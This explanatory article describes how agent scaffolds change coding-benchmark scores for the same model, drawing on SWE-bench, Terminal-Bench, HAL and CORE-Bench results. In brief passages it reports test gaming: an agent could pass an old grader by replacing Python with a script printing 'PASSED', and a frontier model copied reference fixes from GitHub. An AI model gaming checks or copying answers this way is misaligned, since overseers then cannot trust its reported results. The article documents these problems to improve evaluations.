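# How much agent scaffolds change benchmark scores when the model stays the same

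## What is an agent scaffold?

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent, a system that works on a task over many steps and acts on its surroundings. A language model alone only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. The scaffold holds the instructions and tools, assembles the text that goes to the model, runs the commands the model returns, handles errors and ends the run. Anthropic and OpenAI offer scaffolds as products, Claude Code and Codex, while academic groups have written much smaller ones to compare models.

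A scaffold is also commonly called a "harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms. It also notes that "harness" can cause confusion, because a benchmark's "evaluation harness" is the program that gives tasks to an agent and grades the results. That program wraps the agent, whereas a scaffold wraps the model.

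*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. An agent's benchmark score therefore measures the two together, so it can change when the scaffold changes and the model stays the same.

### One GitHub issue, step by step

Most coding scaffolds run a loop that goes back to ReAct, an early design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. A bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows how the loop works. Django's username validators accepted names ending in a line break because they used a search pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines of one file. The bug became a benchmark task, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*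 (2026) reproduces the issue and the fix.

In a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, a run on this issue could go as follows.

1. The scaffold builds the prompt. It combines general instructions with the text of the issue and the location of the repository, the project's folder of code. The prompt in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation also tells the model not to modify the tests, because the grader will use the project's own.
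2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which replies with some reasoning and a command, perhaps a search for "UsernameValidator". Each call to the model is one step.
3. The scaffold picks the command out of the reply, runs it in a container (a sealed-off Linux system with the repository installed) and records the output.
4. The scaffold adds the reply and the output to the history and sends everything back to the model. Over the next few steps the model might print the file, edit the two lines and run a short script that tries a username ending in a line break.
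5. The loop stops when the model produces an agreed completion marker, or when the run reaches its limit on steps or cost.
6. The evaluation program extracts the patch, which is the difference between the original code and the edited code, and runs tests that the model never received.

A step can fail if the model's reply contains no readable command or if a command runs for too long. mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with a core loop of about 100 lines, reports such a failure to the model as if it were ordinary output and continues the run. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) walks through the code for that loop.

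Commercial scaffolds use the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is OpenAI's own account of how it works in Codex. A run ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. Each step resends the earlier history, so the prompt keeps growing, and hundreds of tool calls can exhaust the context window, which is the most text a model can read at one step, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, a process called compaction, and continues.

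### Three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define this loop formally. Their experiments concern medical tasks, but nothing in the definition is specific to medicine. A scaffold consists of three procedures, C, U and T. Given a task x and a starting state s₀, the scaffold repeats three operations for as long as T(sₜ) = 0:

- cₜ = C(sₜ)
- aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)
- (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

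C builds the context, the text that the model receives at step t. The model, written as the probability distribution π over possible replies, produces an action a. This step, the middle line, is the only one the model performs. U executes the action, collects the observation o and updates the state. T determines when to stop. The state s contains the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. After the run ends, the task's grader scores all of it between 0 and 1.

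Most of the familiar parts of a scaffold involve both C and U. For tools, C lists the names and descriptions, and U passes each call to the right program and returns the result. For planning, U stores the plan and C shows it to the model at every step. Memory consists of what U keeps and what C selects from it. Compaction often requires an extra call to the model to write a summary, and Wang and colleagues assign that call to U and count it against the run's budget.

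Retries within a run involve U and T. After a malformed reply, U returns an error message as the observation, and T has to let the loop continue. Restarting the whole task happens outside the loop. Researchers measure how much restarting could help with coverage, the share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts.

The definition helps identify what an experiment has changed. Wang and colleagues built a small scaffold with separate switches for context management, planning and how tools are presented to the model. But a single switch can affect two procedures. For example, hiding tools behind a search function changes both the text from C and the routing in U, so an experiment described as removing one component may change more than that component.

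Production scaffolds contain more than these three letters stand for. Barbaste and colleagues divide them into seven subsystems, including permissions, coordination of several agents and support for extensions. Some of these features serve human users, such as asking before running a risky command, and may have little effect in an automated benchmark run.

### Scaffolds that recur in the evidence

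SWE-agent, a research system from 2024, gave models commands designed for viewing and editing files, which its designers called an agent-computer interface. According to Guo and colleagues, it was the first to show experimentally that redesigning this interface can raise scores without changing the model.

mini-SWE-agent goes the other way. It is a bash-only scaffold, which means that its one tool for acting on the task is a command line (bash is a common command-line program). It keeps the full history without shortening it, and it runs every command in a fresh process, so a change of directory in one command does not affect the next. The SWE-bench team uses it for a leaderboard that is meant to compare models with as little help from the scaffold as possible.

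OpenHands is an open-source platform that stores a run as a permanent log of events and can execute several actions in parallel. Since mid-2026 it can also host other scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

OpenCode, also open source, has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, OpenCode has two main agents called Build and Plan. Build has every tool, while Plan can analyse code and draft plans but has restricted tools. A main agent can hand parts of the work to subagents, which have narrower jobs.

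Claude Code is Anthropic's scaffold for its Claude models. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in it, some of which load only on demand. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code compacts long conversations automatically, and each subagent has its own context window and returns only a summary to the main agent.

Codex CLI is OpenAI's command-line scaffold. Its built-in tools include one for running shell commands and one for updating a plan. It compacts the conversation once the token count passes a threshold. Both companies' scaffolds can run other companies' models, so researchers can test the same model in several scaffolds.

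### The benchmarks and how they grade

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks taken from resolved GitHub issues in 12 Python repositories. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs two groups of tests: tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and tests that passed before and should still pass. A task counts as solved only if both groups pass.

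A configuration is one model in one scaffold with one set of settings. Its usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks it solves with one attempt at each. A point is one percentage point of pass rate, so one task is worth 0.2 points on a 500-task benchmark and about 1.5 points on a 66-task benchmark.

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 |
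| SWE-bench Pro, public split | 2025 | 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 |

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI assembled after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. It became the standard measure of coding agents, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

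One was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were not in the issue. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The audit selected problems that were hard for models, so the percentage does not apply to the rest of the benchmark, but the flawed problems it found make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark.

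The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems and their solutions during training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Both flaws probably also make it harder to detect differences between scaffolds, because a test that rejects correct patches can fail every scaffold alike, and a model that has memorized a fix needs little help from any scaffold.

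OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks come from a wider range of actively maintained projects, and the fixes often span several files. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. The original grading program ran the tests in the container that the agent had just used, so an agent could pass without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". V2 instead applies the patch to a clean copy. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, which leaves little room for higher scores, although a subset of 51 hard tasks still separates weaker systems.

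Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of work, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The tests check whether the agent completed the task, which need not involve a patch. The benchmark's team also supplies a reference scaffold, Terminus 2, that works with any model.

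As the table shows, the name "Terminal-Bench" covers several sets of tasks, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Version 3.0 started a new set, and 4.0 removed 8 of its tasks and revised about 20 more. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now change the first digit of the version number when evaluators must run the agents again, and the second digit when they need only regrade the old runs.

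### What "the same model" has to hold fixed

The same model can be run with different setups. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, containers and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the same models scored significantly higher. Because all three changed together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it replies, is one thing to hold fixed when comparing scaffolds. Dan and colleagues treat it as part of the system under test and report it beside the model and the scaffold. However, Epoch AI notes that some scaffolds on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard impose a level of effort, or adjust it during the run, in ways that an evaluator cannot correct.

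The output limit caps the number of tokens in a single reply. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit this limit, and the maintainers had not turned on a longer one that might have helped. Such failures can look like weakness in the model or the scaffold when the cause is the output limit. Claude Code does not expose all of the settings that control the model's replies, so *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a small relay program that ran between Claude Code and the model. The program set the output limit to 65,536 tokens and fixed the sampling settings, which control how random the replies are.

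The size of the context window determines how soon a scaffold must discard or summarise history. Dan and colleagues gave each model a million-token window when they compared scaffolds.

Time limits can favour fast configurations over slow ones. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task in their main runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit 78 times. In 65 of those cases, it had already written a patch that passed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours, and frontier models rarely or never need more.

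Network access may distort scores the most, because the fixes for these tasks are public. While preparing V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. If one scaffold includes a web tool and another does not, a gap between their scores may reflect access to the answers.

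Researchers disagree about which settings count as part of the scaffold. Wang and colleagues fix the model version, the software that serves it, the context window and the deadline, but they run each scaffold as released and count its output limits and sampling settings as part of it. This suits someone choosing between finished products, but it is a problem for someone testing whether a better editing tool helps, because different output limits could cause the difference in scores. Even with every setting fixed, rerunning the same configuration gives a somewhat different score by chance.

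## How far apart are leaderboard scores for the same model?

Leaderboards commonly show the same model scoring 10 to 20 points higher in one scaffold than in another, and one gap reaches 48 points. Most of these figures come from separate submissions by different teams rather than from experiments that changed only the scaffold. Some of the gaps shrink considerably when examined closely.

### SWE-bench

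GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval-based scaffold to 28.3% with one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A retrieval scaffold searches the repository for files that look relevant, pastes them into the prompt and has the model write a patch. The model cannot run code or open other files in this setup, so the gap probably comes more from having an agent loop at all than from the loop's design.

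For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, Guo and colleagues list scores from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot, a scaffold that takes the model through fixed stages such as reproducing the bug, locating it and checking the patch. However, Anthropic released two versions of the model under that name, and described the October version as better at coding than its earlier models. The SWE-agent entry dates from June 2024, while the OpenHands entry used the October version, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). Without the SWE-agent entry, the scores range only from 49.0% to 53.6%, so the newer model could account for as much as three quarters of the 20-point gap.

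The gap between scaffolds for GPT-4o also depends on whose scores are used. Guo and colleagues list the model at 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. Agentless replaces the agent loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a repair and validating it. When OpenAI ran GPT-4o in Agentless, it scored 33.2%, which would cut the gap by about a third. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, with default settings or the closest documented ones, and warned that its results might differ from the official leaderboard.

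Larger gaps also appear with models from 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues interpret both figures as percentage points in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standardised scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor. The 9.5-point gap between scaffolds is about twice the 4.9-point range across six leading models in SEAL, which score from 41.0% to 45.9%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because leading models are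 selected for high scores, which puts them close together. Including weaker models would widen the range.

Some gaps are very small. On SWE-bench Verified, Guo and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much larger program. The difference is four tasks out of 500.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard has stricter rules than most. Each submission must attempt every task five times and may not change the time limits or computing resources. Guo and colleagues collected entries that name a single model and a scaffold, and found that scores for several models varied widely.

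| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex CLI) | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 20.8 |

Twenty models had results with at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's lowest and highest score was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 models had a gap of at least 10 points. These gaps are much larger than the standard errors of most entries, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

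A model's developer does not always have the best scaffold for it. GPT-5 scores highest in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but Claude Opus 4.6 scores lowest in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores lowest in Google's Gemini CLI. This may be because other teams tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark. For example, an automated search over prompts, tools and other design choices produced Meta-Harness, and Guo and colleagues warn that such a search can overfit to the benchmark's feedback. Part of Meta-Harness's lead might disappear on new tasks.

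Guo and colleagues call this evidence observational, because the submissions may also differ in prompts, software versions and budgets.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Comparisons are cleaner when one team runs all the scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a project that does this with nine models on nine benchmarks. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

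For coding, HAL uses SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The team ran models both in SWE-agent and in its own "generalist" scaffold, which has the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark. SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The gap is largest for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. At low reasoning effort, it solved 54% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 6% with the generalist scaffold. At high effort, it solved 50% and 2%. Both gaps are 48 percentage points, or 24 tasks.

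Other OpenAI models also did very badly in the generalist scaffold. GPT-4.1 fell from 44% to 2%, and o3 fell from 46% to 0%, even though o3's failed run cost $586, more than any other run in that scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort fell only from 54% to 46%. Scores near zero from models that can solve almost half the tasks probably reflect some basic incompatibility with the scaffold. If so, the 48-point gap shows how much a model can lose in an incompatible scaffold, and is a poor guide to the difference between two scaffolds that both work.

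The team could afford to run most configurations only once, and a single run on 50 tasks is imprecise. HAL's leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* includes two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same scaffold, SWE-agent, that scored 14 points apart, at 54% and 68%. Chance may not be the only cause, since the better run cost about half as much, which suggests that something else had changed. An 8-point gap between two scaffolds on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but a 48-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

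### The CORE-Bench case

CORE-Bench Hard, another of HAL's benchmarks, has 45 tasks. In each one, the agent receives the code from a published scientific paper and must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

In November 2025, the HAL team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in a scaffold using Claude Code and got a much higher score. The team spent three days checking his result and published its account in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

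Under the original grading, Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code, 36 points more than in CORE-Agent. But Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading. The benchmark's developers had run each task three times by hand and used the spread of their results to set the range of acceptable answers. Where all three runs gave the same number, the grader rejected answers that differed from it only by a rounding error. It also rejected valid interpretations of some ambiguous questions.

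The team checked the model's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It also removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%. About 36 of the 53 points gained between the first result and the last therefore came with the new scaffold, and about 17 came with the corrected grading.

Comparing 95% with 42% would be misleading, because the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a hand-checked score only for the Claude Code run. The 78% and 42% scores come from the same grader, but that comparison may also be slightly off. The team found that many grading errors show up only with capable agents, which solve tasks by correct methods that the developers had not expected. The original grader may therefore have wrongly marked down the Claude Code run more than the CORE-Agent run.

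The same change of scaffold had very different effects on other Claude models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

For Opus 4.1 the order is reversed, but the difference is only four tasks and could easily be chance. The team was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, were now a hindrance. HAL had assumed that one scaffold could serve many models. After this result, the team considered looking for scaffolds that suit particular models.

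### Why these gaps do not isolate the scaffold

Two leaderboard entries with the same model name may have used different models. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example. Kapoor and colleagues describe a case in which Together AI, a company that hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name developers used to access it. They also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, could send successive calls to copies of a model stored at different numerical precision by default. Such changes are more likely when two runs are further apart in time.

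Reasoning effort often differs too. Guo and colleagues list OpenAI's "GPT-5 family" at 72.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 80.0% in the developer's own scaffold. The 80.0% is for GPT-5.2, a later model than the original GPT-5, which scored 65.0% in mini-SWE-agent at medium effort. The 15-point gap between 65.0% and 80.0% therefore includes the effects of a new model and different settings, as well as any effect of the scaffold.

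Budgets and retries are harder to separate from the scaffold, because the scaffold controls them. According to the SWE-bench team, the main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard includes everything from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. A system that writes five patches and submits the most promising one may score higher than a system that writes one, even if its tools and prompts are no better. Developers' own scores for recent Claude and Gemini models are typically 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results. Guo and colleagues attribute this gap partly to extra computation and selection among candidate patches.

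The set of tasks can also vary. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks did not run reliably on their systems. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason. The effect is probably small, since Epoch AI calculates that leaving out those 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the bash-only leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

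A gap can widen further where a leaderboard accepts single runs, because a team can run its system several times and submit the best result. It is unclear how common this is. If a system's scores across reruns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be, on average, about 2.3 points above the system's true mean.

Comparing only a model's highest and lowest entries has a similar effect. If ten equally good scaffolds had the same random variation and ran once each, the best and worst would be about 6 points apart on average. Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, collected 64 pairs of results for the same model in different scaffolds and found a median gap of 15.6 points. But the pairs from the SWE-bench leaderboards each compare a model's lowest and highest scores, so the median overstates the difference between two scaffolds chosen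 at random.

Donahue's analysis of CORE-Bench also shows how much the choice of entries affects the gap between scaffolds. He concludes that Claude Code beats CORE-Agent by 18 to 36 points for every Claude generation tested, but he leaves out Opus 4.1, which did worse in Claude Code. For Sonnet 4.5, he uses a CORE-Agent run that scored 38%, while the HAL team used a run at high reasoning effort that scored 44%. His choice widens the gap from 18 points to 24.

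Finally, a scaffold can contain answers to the test. Kapoor and colleagues tested models on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. After spending about $1,000, they discovered that the worked examples in the scaffold's prompt included real tasks from the test set, and they discarded the results. The problem was not apparent from the scores alone, and they found it only by using a language model to search the records of the runs.

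## How much does the tool interface matter?

The effect of the tool interface depends heavily on the model. In one controlled experiment from 2026, taking away every general-purpose tool except a command line cut one model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.2% to 10.2% and raised another's from 65.8% to 69.4%. The earliest evidence, from 2024, showed only gains from tools built for the model, which did much better with them than with a bare command line.

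### SWE-agent's tools

The idea of designing tools specifically for models comes from *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024). Human programmers use editors that highlight syntax and flag mistakes. Yang and colleagues argued that language models are a new kind of user, with their own strengths and weaknesses, and need software that suits them. An ordinary Linux command line has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no feedback after a bad edit.

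SWE-agent adds a few commands of its own. Its search commands return at most 50 results, and if there are more, the agent gets a suggestion to narrow the query. A file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines with new text and then displays the changed file. It also runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors such as wrong indentation. If the linter finds a serious error, the scaffold discards the edit and prompts the model to try again.

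With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, while an agent with only the command line solved 11.0%. Both agents had a worked example in their prompts. Removing it from both widened the gap from 7.0 to 9.0 points. The SWE-agent paper's introduction gives a gap of 10.7 points, which matches a comparison between SWE-agent with the example and the command-line agent without it (7.3%).

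Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time.

| Change to SWE-agent | Score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | – |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 7.7 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | 6.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 2.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 5.3 |
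| Full history instead of the last five outputs | 15.0% | 3.0 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent did no better than the plain command-line agent. More surprisingly, SWE-agent did worse with one type of search tool than with no search tool. That tool showed results one at a time, and the model tended to go through every match, which used up its budget. The smaller drops are less certain, since a 3-point drop is only nine tasks.

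Editing remained difficult even with the linter. On the full SWE-bench, 51.7% of runs included at least one failed edit. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit.

Later models need less of this help. On the leaderboards, Claude Opus 4.5 scores almost the same in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenHands. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) describes SWE-agent's conclusion as partly outdated and reports that removing tools from Claude Code and Codex changed pass rates by less than 3 points.

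### A controlled comparison with four models

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold that let them change planning, tools, or context management one at a time. The main loop, the permission rules, and the check for agents that keep repeating the same call stayed fixed.

The study tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion. Each model ran on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 in 22 settings, for a total of 176 combinations. Twenty of the settings combined five ways of managing context with four context window sizes. Another switched off planning, and the last replaced the normal tools with a bash-only interface.

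The normal interface has bash and seven typed tools. A typed tool has a name and a fixed set of arguments, such as a file path and the text to replace. The seven tools read, write and edit files, list folders, find files by name, search file contents, and fetch web pages. The bash-only interface omits all seven. Both interfaces also have tools for updating a plan and recalling old output. Both comparisons use a 128,000-token context window with planning switched on.

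| Model | Benchmark | Typed tools and bash | Bash-only | Cost per task, typed tools → bash-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-bench Verified | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 → $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-bench Verified | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 → $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 → $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 → $1.72 |
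| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 13.5% | 3.4% | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 28.1% | 23.6% | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.9% | 50.6% | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.1% | 43.8% | $2.22 → $2.75 |

Fan and colleagues ran each task once per setting and compared the two interfaces task by task. On SWE-bench Verified, the differences were statistically significant for every model except Nemotron-3 120B. On Terminal-Bench, only the 30B model's loss was significant. The 550B model gained five tasks out of 89, and Mistral gained six.

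The interface also changes which model scores higher. Mistral leads Nemotron-3 550B by 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified with typed tools but trails it by 24 with bash alone. Bash-only rankings such as SWE-bench's leaderboard therefore partly measure how well each model uses a command line.

### Why some models lose and others gain

With only bash, Nemotron-3 30B kept calling tools that were no longer available, and its runs cost little because they stopped early. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run fell from 71 steps to 15. On SWE-bench Verified, 75.4% of its bash-only runs ended without any code edits, compared with 27.8% with typed tools.

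Much of this loss therefore came before the model had tried to fix anything. The loss may also depend on how the scaffold handles a bad tool call. Some of these runs might have recovered if the scaffold had reported the error to the model and continued, as mini-SWE-agent does.

With bash alone, Nemotron-3 550B could do several things in one shell command, and it made 32% fewer tool calls on SWE-bench Verified. The median size of the largest edit in a run rose from 18 lines to 54, and the model re-edited the same file less often. Shorter runs also resend the history fewer times, which helps explain why the cost fell by about half.

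Mistral's results depend on the benchmark. With every tool available, it sent 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench through bash, but only 40.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the typed tools therefore changed how it worked much more on SWE-bench than on Terminal-Bench. Without those tools, 32.8% of its SWE-bench runs ended with no edit, up from 1.2%. The share of failed tasks in which it did not find the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%.

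This explains why the large loss on SWE-bench did not recur on Terminal-Bench. Mistral solved six more Terminal-Bench tasks without typed tools, but that gain could be chance.

The experiment also changed more than the list of tools. The typed file tools block changes to an existing file the model has not read, and they check Python code after each edit. Edits made through bash get neither safeguard. The instructions differ too. The bash-only prompt requires all work on the code to go through bash, but it keeps a line from the normal prompt that describes bash as the tool for "tests, lint, git status/diff". Some models may have followed that line too literally. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their result as the effect of the whole interface.

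### The same edit made in two ways

The Django fix described earlier, which replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines, shows what can go wrong with each kind of tool. With the typed edit tool from this experiment, a model might write:

```
edit_file(
  path     = "django/contrib/auth/validators.py",
  old_text = "regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'",
  new_text = "regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'"
)
```

The scaffold rejects this call because the old text appears twice, once in each of two validators. The model receives an error message with instructions to quote more of the surrounding code or set an option that replaces every match. The failed call uses up a step but leaves the file unchanged. The tool would also reject the edit if the model had not read the whole file, or if the quoted text differed from the file by a single space.

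Repeated text is a common problem for this kind of tool. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), 11 of 97 edits in a similar format failed, all because the quoted text matched in several places.

With bash, the model might use `sed`, a standard program for finding and replacing text:

```
sed -i 's/+$/+\Z/' django/contrib/auth/validators.py
```

This command changes nothing. A `$` at the end of a `sed` search pattern means the end of a line, but these lines end with a quotation mark, so the pattern does not match them. `sed` does not treat a missing match as an error, so the model gets the same empty output as it would after a successful edit.

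Writing `\$` instead of `$` solves that problem and exposes another. The version of `sed` on most Linux systems drops the backslash from `\Z` and inserts a plain letter Z. The file is still valid Python, so a linter would find no fault with it, but Django would now reject almost every username. A correct command needs two more backslashes than the first attempt:

```
sed -i 's/+\$/+\\Z/' django/contrib/auth/validators.py && git diff && python check_username.py
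```

The command also combines several steps by editing both lines, displaying the change and running a test script that the model has already written. With the typed tool, the model would have to read the file first, then make the edit and run the test in separate calls. A model saves steps if it writes such commands reliably, but it may not notice if it gets the backslashes wrong.

Designers of typed tools also have to decide how strictly to match the quoted text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine matching rules in turn, some of which ignore differences in indentation or extra backslashes. Looser matching lets more edits through but can put a change in the wrong place. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found no such silent errors when the quoted text had to match exactly, a rate of about 2% with looser matching, and a rate of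 99% when edits identified the code by line number. SWE-agent's edit command used line numbers, which can go out of date after an earlier edit, so it was important that the viewer showed the updated file after each edit.

The edit format alone can greatly change scores on a test that consists mostly of editing. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, _can1357 (2026) tried three formats with 16 models on 180 small bugs, each made by altering a file from the React codebase. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with Codex-style patches and 68.3% with a new format that gives each line a short tag, so the model can refer to the line without copying it.

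The post's author invented the new format, and the test suits it well. The models could read, edit and write files but had no command line, and most of the fixes were simple. An agent in a full scaffold can change a file in other ways after an edit fails, so a better format would probably raise its score by much less.

### Typed tools that add no new abilities

Some typed tools only repackage what bash can already do. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested such tools with three models and six interfaces. They ran each combination ten times on 65 tasks from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark of more recent GitHub issues, for 11,700 runs in total. One interface added four simple tools to bash, for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files.

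Each model's average pass rate was broadly similar across the interfaces. Qwen3-Coder 30B, which is about the size of the smallest Nemotron, did not fall sharply with bash alone, but its results were more consistent when it used the typed tools. Xu and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If a model solves a task in c out of n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

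For nine attempts, this chance rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen, but only from 26.6% to 28.0% for Kimi K2.5 and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen's gain equals about five tasks, but it persisted when Xu and colleagues ran each task 30 times.

A likely reason is that Qwen made fewer mistakes with typed tools. Its broken edits fell from 1.64 per run to 0.19, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. But its calls to the wrong file or folder rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the typed tools report errors that a shell command can hide. The two stronger models rarely made such mistakes even without typed tools.

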